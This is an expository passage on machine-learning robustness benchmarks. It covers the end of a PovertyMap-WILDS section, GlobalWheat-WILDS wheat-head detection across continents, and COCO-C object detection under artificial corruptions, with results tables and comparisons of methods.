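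| Work | WILDS country splits | What the test holds out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Yes, five folds | 4–5 countries | Overall r 0.78, worse of urban and rural 0.45 |
| Crasto and Rolf | Yes, five folds | 4–5 countries | Overall r 0.82, worse of urban and rural 0.57 |
| Wang and colleagues | WILDS data, one split described | 5 countries | Overall r 0.82 |
| Zheng and colleagues | No | One country at a time, out of 34 | r² above 0.65 |
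| Pettersson and Daoud | No | Whole surveys, but not whole countries | R² 0.57 |
| Pettersson and colleagues | No | Separate areas in the same countries | R² 0.75 |

### The supply of survey labels

All of these models depend on household surveys, mostly from the DHS, for training and testing. The main funder of the DHS was the United States Agency for International Development, which the US government closed in 2025. Zheng and colleagues say resources for the DHS and similar surveys are declining, and they present Tempov partly as a response. After initial training on a 2008 census, Tempov matched competing foundation models that used a full 2016 survey of Malawi, with data from only 144 of the survey's places.

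Old wealth labels are a poor substitute for new ones. Zheng and colleagues tested how well a census predicts wealth in the same places ten years later. R² was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique, where the 2007 figures predicted 2017 wealth less accurately than a single national average would have. The labels in PovertyMap-WILDS end in 2016, and its splits hold out countries but not years. A good score is therefore evidence about unseen places in the same period, and a map of present wealth needs a further test against recent surveys. Pettersson and colleagues, whose error margins also require recent survey data, recommend that any aid programme pay for a small, recent survey in each region where it uses a satellite map, and repeat it as conditions change.

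## GlobalWheat-WILDS: finding wheat heads on unseen continents

Wheat breeders grow many varieties side by side in small plots and keep the most promising ones. Yield depends on the number of plants, the heads per unit area, the grains per head and the weight of each grain, so breeders want a head count for every plot. People still count heads by hand in the field, which David, Madec and colleagues (2020) describe in *Global Wheat Head Detection (GWHD) dataset* as labour-intensive, with a measurement error of around 10%. A camera and a detector could cover far more plots, but researchers had mostly trained and tested detectors on a few fields of their own. GlobalWheat-WILDS measures how well a detector trained in Europe finds wheat heads in North America and Australia.

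### Gathering and labelling the photographs

David and colleagues pooled photographs from nine institutions in seven countries for the first Global Wheat Head dataset. The cameras were hand-held or mounted on carts, small vehicles or gantries, and pointed straight down from 1.8 to 3 metres. A wheat head is about 1.5 cm wide and 10 cm long, but its size in pixels depended on the camera, so they resized some photographs to bring the heads to a similar scale. They then cut the photographs into squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At 0.4 mm per pixel, a square shows about 41 by 41 cm of ground. The 2020 release had 4,698 squares and 188,445 labelled heads. About 100 squares contained no heads.

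David and colleagues trained a detector on two of the eleven collections and had people correct the boxes it proposed for unlabelled images, which made labelling four times as fast. Two reviewers from outside the institution that took the photographs then checked the boxes.

Some heads were hard to label, and two careful people could draw different boxes around the same head even with written rules. Labellers drew a box around a partly hidden head only if at least one spikelet, a small cluster of flowers on the head, was visible. A head at the edge of the image needed more than 30% of its base in view. Labellers left out the awns, the long bristles on some varieties, when these would have made the box too large.

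A public competition in 2020 exposed inconsistent labels and an unbalanced test set. For the second release, described by David, Serouart and colleagues (2021), in *Global Wheat Head Detection 2021*, the team relabelled the old images and added new ones, including some from five more countries. The result has 6,515 images and 275,187 heads from 16 institutions in 12 countries. It is also better organized for studying shift. The first release often combined several growth stages from one location, while the second has 47 sessions, nearly all of them with a single place, date and camera. (The exception is a Japanese collection from many farms over several years.)

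### Europe for training, other continents for testing

Koh and colleagues used the second release for WILDS and divided it by continent.

| Part | Sessions | Countries | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18 | France, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom, Belgium | 2,943 |
| ID validation | The same 18 | The same | 357 |
| ID test | The same 18 | The same | 357 |
| OOD validation | 8 | Japan, China, Sudan | 1,424 |
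| OOD test | 21 | United States, Mexico, Canada, Australia | 1,434 |

France supplies 13 of the 18 training sessions, so the training set is less varied than a list of five countries suggests.

Published descriptions of this split conflict. One table caption in the WILDS paper lists Africa as a test continent, and David and colleagues describe a "GlobalWheat-WILDS" split with Sudan in the test set and Australia in validation. The WILDS paper's list of sessions, like the table above, puts Australia in the test set and Sudan in validation. The paper's results for individual sessions match that list, since they include eleven Australian sessions and none from Sudan.

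### Scoring boxes around uncertain outlines

The score starts from the accuracy on one image, $TP/(TP+FN+FP)$, where TP is the number of heads found, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. A predicted box matches a labelled head if their IoU is above 0.5.

Suppose an image has 40 labelled heads and the detector draws 34 boxes, of which 30 match. It has missed 10 heads and made 4 false alarms, so its accuracy is 30/44, or 68%. A breeder who only needs the number of heads would get 34 instead of 40, an error of 15%. If the detector had drawn 40 boxes with the same 30 matches, the count would be right because the 10 false alarms would offset the 10 missed heads, but the accuracy would fall to 30/50, or 60%, because it includes both kinds of error.

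For the final score, Koh and colleagues average the accuracy over the images in each session and then average the session results. If $A_s$ is the mean image accuracy in session $s$, the score on the 21 test sessions is

$$\frac{A_1+A_2+\cdots+A_{21}}{21}.$$

Test sessions range from 14 to 200 images. If the score were averaged over images instead of sessions, the Canadian session alone would make up a seventh of it. Koh and colleagues score some other datasets by the worst group, but they don't do so here because some sessions are simply harder than others.

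GlobalWheat-WILDS uses accuracy rather than average precision (AP) because the wheat competitions had used it, and it sets a permissive IoU threshold because stems and awns blur the outline of a head. The usual COCO version of AP also rewards much tighter boxes. If a labeller's box is 1.5 by 10 cm and the detector's is half a centimetre wider, the IoU is 15/20, or 0.75. The detector's box easily passes a threshold of 0.5 but fails the four strictest COCO thresholds, even though the detector has found the head and may have outlined it as well as the labeller did. A drawback of accuracy is that it depends on how confident a detector must be before it reports a box, whereas AP summarizes performance over all such cutoffs.

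Images without wheat heads are also a problem, because a detector gets 100% on them if it draws no boxes and 0% if it draws even one. In one Australian session, 88% of the images are empty. Koh and colleagues tested on eight images from this session in their mixed-to-test comparison, so a single false box in an empty image lowers session accuracy by 12.5 points and the average over all 21 sessions by 0.6 points. Their baseline's score on this session mostly reflects how often it drew no boxes on empty images. The score was 76.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points over three training runs.

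### The loss outside Europe

The baseline is a Faster R-CNN pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. Koh and colleagues trained it on the European wheat images three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The last two rows of the table report results on only half of each test session, because the mixed-to-test comparison uses the other half for training.

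| Training data | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Europe (ID test) | 77.1% |
| Europe | Asia and Sudan (OOD validation) | 68.6% |
| Europe | North America and Australia (OOD test) | 51.2% |
| Europe | Half of the OOD test set | 49.6% |
| Europe and the other half of the OOD test set | Half of the OOD test set | 63.3% |

The raw gap is 77.1 − 51.2 = 25.9 points, but the mixed-to-test gap is only 13.7 because the test photographs are harder than the European ones. Even a detector trained on images from every test session reached only 63.3%, 13.8 points below the European score. About half of the loss therefore comes from the shift and half from the difficulty of the images.

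The OOD validation score also predicts the test score poorly. A developer who tried the detector in Japan, China and Sudan would expect about 69% accuracy on new continents but get 51%. The validation sessions can still help developers choose between models.

### Why some fields lose more than others

The averages combine very different results. The table below groups Koh and colleagues' 21 test sessions by site and gives the mean for each group, with gaps calculated before rounding.

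| Site and camera platform | Sessions | Mixed-to-test | Trained on Europe only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan, Canada (tractor) | 1 | 78.3% | 77.1% | 1.2 |
| Queensland, Australia, 2015 (tractor) | 6 | 63.1% | 55.2% | 8.0 |
| Ciudad Obregón, Mexico (cart) | 3 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 11.8 |
| Queensland, Australia, 2020 (hand-held) | 5 | 58.9% | 45.2% | 13.7 |
| Kansas, United States (tractor) | 4 | 72.2% | 50.9% | 21.3 |
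| Arizona, United States (gantry) | 2 | 41.8% | 17.0% | 24.9 |

The European detector was as accurate in Saskatchewan as in Europe, and training on Canadian images hardly helped. Kansas is the clearest example of harm from the shift itself. The mixed detector reached 72% there, so the images are not especially hard, but the European detector lost 21 points. In Arizona, the images are hard and the shift also does harm. In the Arizona session with ripening wheat, Terraref 1, accuracy was 17.9% for the European detector and only 48.9% for the mixed one.

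Koh and colleagues conclude that the site matters a lot, but they could not tell which of its features cause the loss. They argue against growth stage as the main cause. The four Kansas sessions cover wheat from just after flowering to ripening, and their gaps are similar, between 19.6 and 24.4 points.

The camera platform doesn't fully explain the losses either. The European detector's performance barely dropped on tractor photographs from Saskatchewan, although no European session used a tractor. *Global Wheat Head Detection Challenges* (David, Ogidi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 2020 Australian photographs came from a hand-held Sony RX0, the same model that took many of the French training images. The detector still lost 13.7 points on them, more than on the older Australian photographs taken from a tractor.

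Crowding probably widens the gap in some fields. Two of the 2015 Australian sessions took place at the same site five days apart, with the same kind of platform and the same recorded growth stage. One has about 123 heads per image and a gap of 15.8 points, and the other has 38 heads per image and a gap of 3.9. The test used only 15 images from each, and the light or the varieties may also have differed. Crowding cannot be the only cause, because the two Arizona sessions, which have strong contrast and hidden heads, average only 23 and 12 heads per image.

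These comparisons can rule out simple explanations, but they cannot show how much each cause contributes to the drop in performance. Measuring that would require photographing the same plots with different cameras, or growing the same varieties in several countries.

### Group DRO and missing augmentation

Group DRO, which concentrates training on the domain with the highest loss, did not help. With each session as a domain, it scored 47.9% on the OOD test set, compared with 51.2% for ERM, and it was also slightly worse in Europe and on the validation continents. The 3.3-point difference is not much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which is about 2 points. Possibly the session with the highest loss is hard because of its labels or hidden heads, so training more on it does little to improve detection in unseen locations such as Kansas.

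Koh and colleagues also trained the baseline without *data augmentation*, the common practice of randomly altering training images, for example by changing their brightness or flipping them, so that a model sees more variety. They suggest that augmentation could reduce the gap. It is unlikely to eliminate the gap, because earlier detectors trained with augmentation on the first wheat dataset still had gaps.

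### What the competition winners did

Two competitions show how much accuracy on unseen fields can be improved with determined effort. The first attracted 2,245 competitors in 2020 and the second 432 in 2021. In both, entrants trained their detectors on labelled images and could test them up to 50 times on a public validation set with visible images but hidden labels. A separate test set determined the final ranking.

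In 2021, the winning entry reached an accuracy of 70.0%. David and colleagues report 47.4% for a Faster R-CNN on the same test, and the 2021 dataset paper reports 49.2%, so the winner scored more than 20 points higher than an ordinary detector. None of the top three entries in either year used a new architecture or a method designed for domain shift. They started from standard detectors such as YOLOv5 and EfficientDet and added techniques common in competitions.

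All six used augmentation that mixes training images, such as blending two photographs or joining parts of several into a mosaic. They also ran their detectors on altered copies of each test image and merged the overlapping boxes, and most combined several models. All six trained on pseudo-labels, which were their own predictions for the unlabelled validation images. In 2020, the organizers had drawn the validation and test images at random from the same collections, so the pseudo-labelled images came from the same fields as the final test images, which made this training a form of unsupervised domain adaptation. For 2021, the organizers put each session entirely in either validation or test, although some institutions contributed to both.

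The published results do not show how much each technique contributed. David and colleagues found it difficult to isolate the effect of any one kind of augmentation, perhaps because the effect depends on the detector. They also found that the 2021 winner was better mainly because it missed fewer heads, although small heads remained a problem. It was ahead in almost every session, but not in one of the two from Arizona. The winners and the baseline struggled with the same sessions, which agrees with the evidence from WILDS that some photographs are hard for any detector.

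The rules also affected who won. The 2020 score averaged accuracy over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.75 and gave every image equal weight, so it favoured entries that drew tight boxes and did well on large collections. The top three entries scored 69.0%, 68.8% and 68.4%. When David and colleagues retrained these entries on the 2021 data and applied the 2021 score, which uses a threshold of 0.5 and gives every session equal weight, the runner-up came first. David, Ogidi and colleagues (2021), in *Global Wheat Challenge 2020*, had already concluded that the competition's design influenced which entries won.

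### A foundation model for wheat

More recent work has replaced the general-purpose backbone with one trained on crops. For *FoMo4Wheat*, Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.5 million wheat images from 30 sites in 10 countries. They used these images, without labels, to continue training DINOv2, a foundation model for general photographs. In one part of this training, patches of an image are hidden from the network, and it is trained to predict the features that a second copy of the network computes from the complete image. They then froze the backbone and trained only small added parts for each task.

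The benefit was small for detecting heads in photographs taken near the ground. The largest version reached an AP of 36.6, compared with 36.0 for DINOv2 with the same added parts, and the two smaller versions gained 0.3 and 0.9 points. The largest version scored 74.0 with a single IoU threshold of 0.5, so the low AP is due in large part to the requirement for tight boxes, the weakness of AP for wheat described above.

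Drone photographs were a harder test because the detectors had trained only on images taken from the ground. At a resolution of 0.6 mm per pixel, the wheat backbone raised AP from 28.4 to 32.1 for the medium-sized model, but only from 34.2 to 35.4 for the largest. Wheat images appear to help most when the view is unfamiliar, and less when the general model is already very large. The two drone test sets contain only 100 and 120 images.

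Han and colleagues did not report a score on the WILDS split. A score would be hard to interpret, because their unlabelled collection includes photographs from Gatton, Queensland, in 2015, the same place and year as six of the WILDS test sessions. The backbone may therefore have been trained on images of those fields, though without bounding boxes.

### From boxes to leaves and stems

The wheat backbone had a larger effect on segmentation. The Global Wheat Full Semantic Segmentation dataset (GWFSS), a companion to the head-detection data, has 1,096 images with every pixel labeled as head, leaf, stem or background. On this dataset, the largest version of FoMo4Wheat raised mIoU from 70.6 to 76.5. Most of the gain came from stems, whose IoU rose from 37.5 to 52.7. Stems are thin and easily lost among leaves, so general features may miss details that are needed to segment them but matter little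 for finding a whole head. Han and colleagues used 876 images for training and 220 for testing, and they do not present this as a test on unseen regions.

A 2025 competition on GWFSS did include such a test. Cao, Hu and Lu (2025) report in *First Place Solution to the MLCAS 2025 GWFSS Challenge* that entrants had 99 labelled images and 64,368 unlabelled ones from nine domains. Entrants developed their models on 99 more images from those nine domains, and the final test used 110 images from a tenth domain. The rules allowed only backbones trained on ImageNet, which excluded FoMo4Wheat.

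Cao and colleagues won with an mIoU of 0.77 on the familiar domains and 0.75 on the new one. Every other team with both scores on the leaderboard lost more, generally between 0.03 and 0.06. These losses look small compared with the 26-point loss in WILDS, but the competition had no mixed-to-test control, and the new domain may have been easier or harder than the others.

Cao and colleagues credit their small drop in performance on the new domain mainly to training on pseudo-labels for 4,500 unlabelled images, chosen because they seemed to contain many stems. They report the effect of each step only on the familiar domains, where this training raised mIoU from 0.729 to 0.743. Enlarging each test image and segmenting it at several scales gave a larger gain, raising mIoU to 0.770. It is not clear which step limited the drop on the new domain, because they give no such breakdown for it.

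### Validation images that are too familiar

Testing a detector on a random sample of the labelled field images gives a misleading estimate of how well it works, because a test image may show a plot next to one in the training set, or even come from the same original photograph. David and colleagues cut up to six squares from a single photograph for the 2020 dataset. If the European split in WILDS put squares from the same photograph in both the training and test sets, this would have raised the ID score of 77.1% somewhat.

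Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, measured how large this kind of error can be. They held out the wheat images from Tokyo and Nanjing as a test set and divided the rest into training and validation sets in two ways. With a random division, a small YOLOv8 detector scored a mean AP of 80.0 on the validation set and 61.5 on the test set, so the validation score was 18.5 points too high.

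Patil and colleagues' alternative keeps similar images together. It uses DINOv2 to turn each image into a list of numbers, links any two images whose lists are similar enough, and treats every chain of linked images as one cluster, which goes entirely into one part of the data. The method had no information about location, but its clusters largely matched the real regions. The validation score fell to 70.0, while the test score hardly changed, at 62.5. The new division did little to improve the detector, but it removed more than half of the error in the developer's estimate. The estimate was still 7.5 points too high; holding out some regions cannot reproduce the shift to a continent that is missing altogether.

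Patil and colleagues also changed the training. After each phase, their method raises the probability $P_g$ of drawing images from a group $g$ according to a difficulty score $\Delta_g$:

$$P_g^{\text{new}}=\frac{P_g\,e^{\eta\Delta_g}}{\sum_j P_j\,e^{\eta\Delta_j}},$$

where $\eta$ sets how strongly training favours the difficult groups. A final phase returns to uniform sampling. The test score of the small detector rose from 62.5 to 68.0, an encouraging contrast with the failure of Group DRO in WILDS. The gentler weighting may be the reason, but the detector, the groups and the test set also differ, and the published comparison gives no spread over repeated runs.

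For a larger YOLOv5 detector, they report an increase from 70.0 to 72.0, but this comparison is doubtful. They took their reference result for wheat from a public winning solution, and 70.0 is also the score of the 2021 competition winner, which used YOLOv5. If the 70.0 is that winner's score, it was measured on a different set of sessions, and the two numbers do not show an improvement.

### Wheat scores that cannot be compared

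Many papers report results on "the Global Wheat dataset" without using the WILDS split or metric. The results in the table below cannot be ranked against each other.

| Result | Test images | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS baseline (Koh and colleagues) | 21 sessions in North America and Australia | Accuracy at IoU 0.5, averaged over sessions | 51.2% |
| Winner of the 2020 competition | Australia, Japan and China | Accuracy over IoU 0.5 to 0.75, averaged over images | 69.0% |
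| Winner of the 2021 competition | 18 sessions in North America, Australia, Asia and Sudan | Accuracy at IoU 0.5, averaged over sessions | 70.0% |
| FoMo4Wheat (Han and colleagues) | 1,382 images from the Global Wheat data | AP | 36.6 |
| Small YOLOv8 detector (Patil and colleagues) | Japan and China | Mean AP | 68.0 |

The 2021 competition is the easiest to confuse with WILDS, because the two share a scoring rule and 14 test sessions. The other seven WILDS test sessions, six from Australia and the one from Saskatchewan, were in the competition's validation set. A detector built under the competition's rules may therefore have trained on pseudo-labels for those images. Its developers would have to retrain it without those images before its WILDS score could measure performance on unseen fields.

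## COCO-C: object detection on artificially degraded images

COCO-C takes ordinary photographs and changes one thing at a time, whereas the wheat fields differ in many ways at once. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, by Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), introduced COCO-C with two companion datasets, Pascal-C and Cityscapes-C. Their main concern was driverless cars, whose cameras must work in weather that the training images may not show.

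### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

COCO-C takes its method from ImageNet-C, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich's test for image classifiers. Michaelis and colleagues adapted the ImageNet-C code to photographs of any size and shape. COCO-C has 15 types of damage, or *corruptions*, in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
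| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Shot noise imitates the grain of photographs taken in dim light, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The frost corruption overlays parts of real frost photographs on the image. Each of the 15 corruptions has five severity levels, so every original image has 75 damaged versions. COCO-C applies the corruptions to the 5,000 images of the COCO 2017 validation set, producing 375,000 test images. Pascal-C uses the 2007 test set of Pascal VOC, and Cityscapes-C uses the Cityscapes validation set.

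Michaelis and colleagues forbid training on any of the 15 corruptions because they want to measure how well a detector handles corruptions it has not seen. They cite earlier experiments in which training a network on one type of distortion did not improve its performance on others. A detector trained on the test corruptions could therefore score well and still fail on a new one.

The benchmark provides four other corruptions for choosing settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Speckle noise and Gaussian blur closely resemble some of the test corruptions, so a developer who tunes on them learns something about the test's noise and blur.

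### Corrupted performance, absolute and relative

The main score is *mean performance under corruption* (mPC). Let $P_{c,s}$ be a detector's score on images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The mPC is the average over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity:

$$\text{mPC}=\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}.$$

*Relative performance under corruption* (rPC) is the share of the clean score that remains:

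$$\text{rPC}=\frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The underlying score $P$ is COCO-style AP for COCO and Cityscapes, and AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for Pascal. A Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone has an AP of 36.3 on clean COCO images and an mPC of 18.2, so it keeps about half of its performance.

Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC but also ask for clean performance and rPC, because a higher mPC can come from either. mPC equals the clean score multiplied by rPC, so it rises when a detector improves on clean images, even if the detector still loses the same share of its performance under corruption. Cascade Mask R-CNN, a more elaborate detector with the same backbone as Faster R-CNN, raises clean AP from 36.3 to 41.2 and mPC from 18.2 to 20.7. Both have an rPC of 50.2%, which means both lose about half their performance under corruption.

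### Stronger backbones and more elaborate heads

A detector consists of a backbone, which turns the image into features, and a *head*, which turns the features into boxes and classes. Michaelis and colleagues compared improvements to each part by testing detectors that others had trained on ordinary COCO images.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
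| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 54.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, smaller version | 40.1 | 22.3 | 55.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101, larger version | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 50.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 49.7% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101, larger version | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7% |

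Faster R-CNN with the largest backbone and Cascade Mask R-CNN with the smallest score almost the same on clean images (41.3 and 41.2), but the Faster R-CNN model scores 2.7 points higher on corrupted images. The largest backbone improves on the ordinary Faster R-CNN by 5.0 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones, so its whole improvement carries over to corrupted images. Only about half of the improvement from Cascade Mask R-CNN's better head carries over.

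Michaelis and colleagues found that every corruption except the blurs lowers a detector's score by a roughly fixed number of points, whichever backbone it has. They suggest that a head cannot recover information that the backbone has lost. Consistent with this, replacing some of the filters in the ResNet-50 backbone with ones that can adapt their shape raised Faster R-CNN to 40.0 on clean images and 22.4 on corrupted ones. Cascade R-CNN, with a similar clean score, reached only 20.1 on corrupted images. Hybrid Task Cascade did best, but it combines a strong backbone, a better head and extra training data, so its result does not show what each contributes.

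The loss also depends on the dataset. The ordinary Faster R-CNN keeps 60% of its clean-image score on Pascal (falling from 80.5 to 48.6), 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes (falling from 36.4 to 12.2). Pascal's looser scoring rule raises its figure, because a box that shifts slightly in a blurred image can still pass an IoU threshold of 0.5.

Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in Cityscapes. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that object size matters. On pixelated COCO images, detectors kept more of their performance on objects larger than 96 by 96 pixels than on those smaller than 32 by 32. The detectors also did well when an image contained a single object and lost more performance as the number rose above three. Overlap between objects made almost no difference.

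### Training on stylized copies

Earlier work had found that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur. Noise and blur destroy texture before they destroy an object's outline, so Michaelis and colleagues tried to make detectors rely more on shape by giving the training images random textures.

They used a method called AdaIN, which combines the content of one image with the style of another. A network computes features $x$ from the photograph and features $y$ from a painting. AdaIN then gives each channel of the photograph's features the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the same channel in the painting:

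$$\text{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y).$$

A second network turns the result back into an image. A photograph of a bus might take on the brushstrokes and colours of a randomly chosen painting. The bus stays in the same place, so the original boxes remain valid and the new images need no labelling.

Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on the original images, on the stylized copies alone, and on both together.

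| Dataset | Training images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | Original | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
| Pascal | Stylized | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5% |
| Pascal | Both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9% |
| COCO | Original | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| COCO | Stylized | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| COCO | Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |
| Cityscapes | Original | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Cityscapes | Stylized | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
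| Cityscapes | Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

Training on both gives the highest mPC on all three datasets. The gain is largest on Cityscapes, where mPC rises by 41% and the clean score hardly changes. On COCO, mPC rises by 12%, but the clean score falls by 1.7 points.

rPC is a poor score on its own. On COCO, the detector trained only on stylized images has the highest rPC of the three, 65.6%, but the lowest mPC. Its rPC is high mainly because its performance on clean images is low.

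Stylizing only the ImageNet images used to pretrain the backbone helped less. In a slightly different version of Faster R-CNN, the best such variant raised mPC on COCO from 15.5 to 16.2. The comparison leaves out other strong augmentations, so it does not show that painted textures work better than other ways of varying the training images.

### Why the size of the pixel change predicts little

One might expect a corruption to do more harm the more it changes the pixels. A common measure of the change is the root mean square error,

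$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x'_i-x_i)^2},$$

where $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the original and corrupted values of pixel $i$. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255. Making every pixel brighter by 50 gives an RMSE of 50. Changing 3% of the pixels by 150 and leaving the rest alone gives an RMSE of only 26.

The brighter image is nevertheless easier for a detector, because neighbouring pixels differ by as much as before and the edges of objects remain intact. The scattered specks create false edges across the picture. Michaelis and colleagues found the same pattern on Pascal-C. Impulse noise greatly harms detection even though it changes few pixels, while fog and brightness change the pixels a lot but preserve local structure.

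Across corruptions, the correlation between RMSE and rPC was 0.45, so detectors tended to keep *more* of their performance when the pixels changed more. SSIM, a measure of perceived similarity, also had a weak correlation with rPC (0.48), but in the expected direction, with detectors tending to keep more of their performance when the degraded images looked more like the originals. With only 15 corruptions, correlations of this size could be due to chance.

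Newer detectors have similar weaknesses. *VLOD-TTA* (Belal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for a small version of YOLO-World, a fast detector. It scored 78.6 on clean Pascal images, 73.6 with changed brightness and 70.4 in artificial fog, but 11.3 with frosted-glass blur and 8.9 with pixelation. An average such as mPC conceals these differences, so a developer whose camera often produces blurred images needs the score for blur.

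### From artificial corruptions to real weather

Michaelis and colleagues claim that models that perform better on their artificial corruptions also perform better in real rain, snow and fog. They tested this with the same three kinds of training on two other driving datasets.

BDD100K contains real driving videos with labels for weather and time of day. In the weather test, the training images show clear weather, and the test images include 725 each from clear, rainy and snowy conditions. A second test uses daytime images for training and night images for testing. Foggy Cityscapes adds simulated fog to Cityscapes images. An attenuation coefficient $\beta$ sets the fog's density, and a fraction $e^{-\beta d}$ of the light from an object $d$ metres away reaches the camera. For a car 50 metres away, this is 78% in the lightest fog and 37% in the densest.

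| Test images | Original training images | Stylized | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, clear | 27.8 | 20.9 | 27.7 |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 24.0 | 30.0 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |
| Cityscapes, no fog | 36.4 | 28.5 | 36.3 |
| Simulated fog, β = 0.005 per metre | 30.2 | 26.2 | 32.2 |
| Simulated fog, β = 0.01 per metre | 25.1 | 24.7 | 29.9 |
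| Simulated fog, β = 0.02 per metre | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |

The ordinary detector's AP fell by only 0.2 points, or less than 1%, in rain. Many of the images labelled as rainy show only a wet road, so this result doesn't mean that detectors can handle heavy rain. AP fell by 15% in snow, 28% at night and almost half in the densest simulated fog.

Adding stylized images helped in every difficult condition, which supports the claim, but the gain was far larger in simulated conditions than in real ones. It was 5.0 points on Cityscapes-C and 7.5 in the densest simulated fog, but only 1.0 at night, 0.6 in snow and 0.4 in rain. The two smallest gains could be noise, since there were 725 images per weather condition and no published measure of how much results varied between repeated runs.

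The detector trained only on stylized images is a counterexample. It beats the ordinary detector on Cityscapes-C, by 14.7 to 12.2, and in the densest simulated fog, but it is almost five points worse in real snow and at night. The comparison is not exact because the models were trained on different datasets, but choosing a training method by its scores on corrupted images would have meant picking the worse one for BDD100K.

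The evidence has two other gaps. Foggy Cityscapes is itself artificial, and BDD100K had too few foggy validation images, only 13, for a test in real fog. The BDD100K experiments also lack a mixed-to-test comparison, so part of the 28% loss at night may come from the difficulty of the photographs. (For segmentation, researchers have since compared artificial corruptions with real bad weather using ACDC.)

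### DetecBench and the worst case

Michaelis and colleagues tested nine combinations of detector and backbone on COCO. DetecBench, the detection part of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), covers 61 detectors, including recent ones based on transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image to one another. It uses only artificial shifts: the 15 corruptions at severity 3, and *3D corruptions*, which use estimated depth to imitate effects such as fog that thickens with distance.

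Instead of the average, they report the lowest AP that any corruption causes at severity 3:

$$\text{GAM}_3=\min_c P_{c,3}.$$

A detector's AP on its worst corruption can be far below its average. Belal and colleagues report an average AP of 20.6 over the 15 corruptions for a small version of Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts. Its AP is about 44 in fog but only 5.3 with pixelation.

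Every detector in DetecBench scores very low on its worst corruption. Detectors still score reasonably under most corruptions, but they fail almost completely under 3D fog and two kinds of 3D motion blur. A detector's average score on the original corruptions still closely predicts how it ranks on the 3D ones. A developer can therefore use the simpler, original corruptions to choose between detectors, but not to estimate how well the chosen one will work in more realistic blur or fog.

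Detectors with higher clean scores also tend to have higher corrupted scores, so a COCO-C ranking is partly a ranking of ordinary detection ability, as expected from the formula for mPC. Transformer backbones generally do better under corruption than convolutional ones, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional backbone, comes close. The number of parameters matters only moderately. These findings agree with the 2019 result that the backbone matters most, but the detectors compared also differ in ways other than their backbones.

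### Detectors that take text prompts

Faster R-CNN can find only the classes in its training labels. Newer detectors such as Grounding DINO take the names of the objects to find as text and match image regions to the words. These detectors learn from large collections of labelled and captioned images, often without any COCO boxes.

*Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests six of them, some in two versions, on all three corruption benchmarks. Five of the results for COCO and Cityscapes are below.

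| Detector | COCO: clean AP | mPC | rPC | Cityscapes: clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegionCLIP, ResNet-50 | 13.4 | 5.6 | 42.2% | 3.2 | 2.3 | 72.4% |
| GLIP-T (B) | 44.9 | 27.8 | 62.0% | 25.2 | 17.6 | 70.0% |
| YOLO-World, large | 45.7 | 28.5 | 62.3% | 25.9 | 18.8 | 72.6% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-T | 48.5 | 32.3 | 66.7% | 30.6 | 21.1 | 68.9% |
| OV-DINO (B) | 53.5 | 35.8 | 67.0% | 34.9 | 24.8 | 70.9% |

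OV-DINO has the highest mPC on COCO-C, 35.8, which is a third below its score on clean images. Faster R-CNN scored about half as much in 2019, but Hybrid Task Cascade reached 32.7 that same year, only 3.1 points below OV-DINO and slightly above Grounding DINO. Hybrid Task Cascade had the advantage of training on COCO's own labels.

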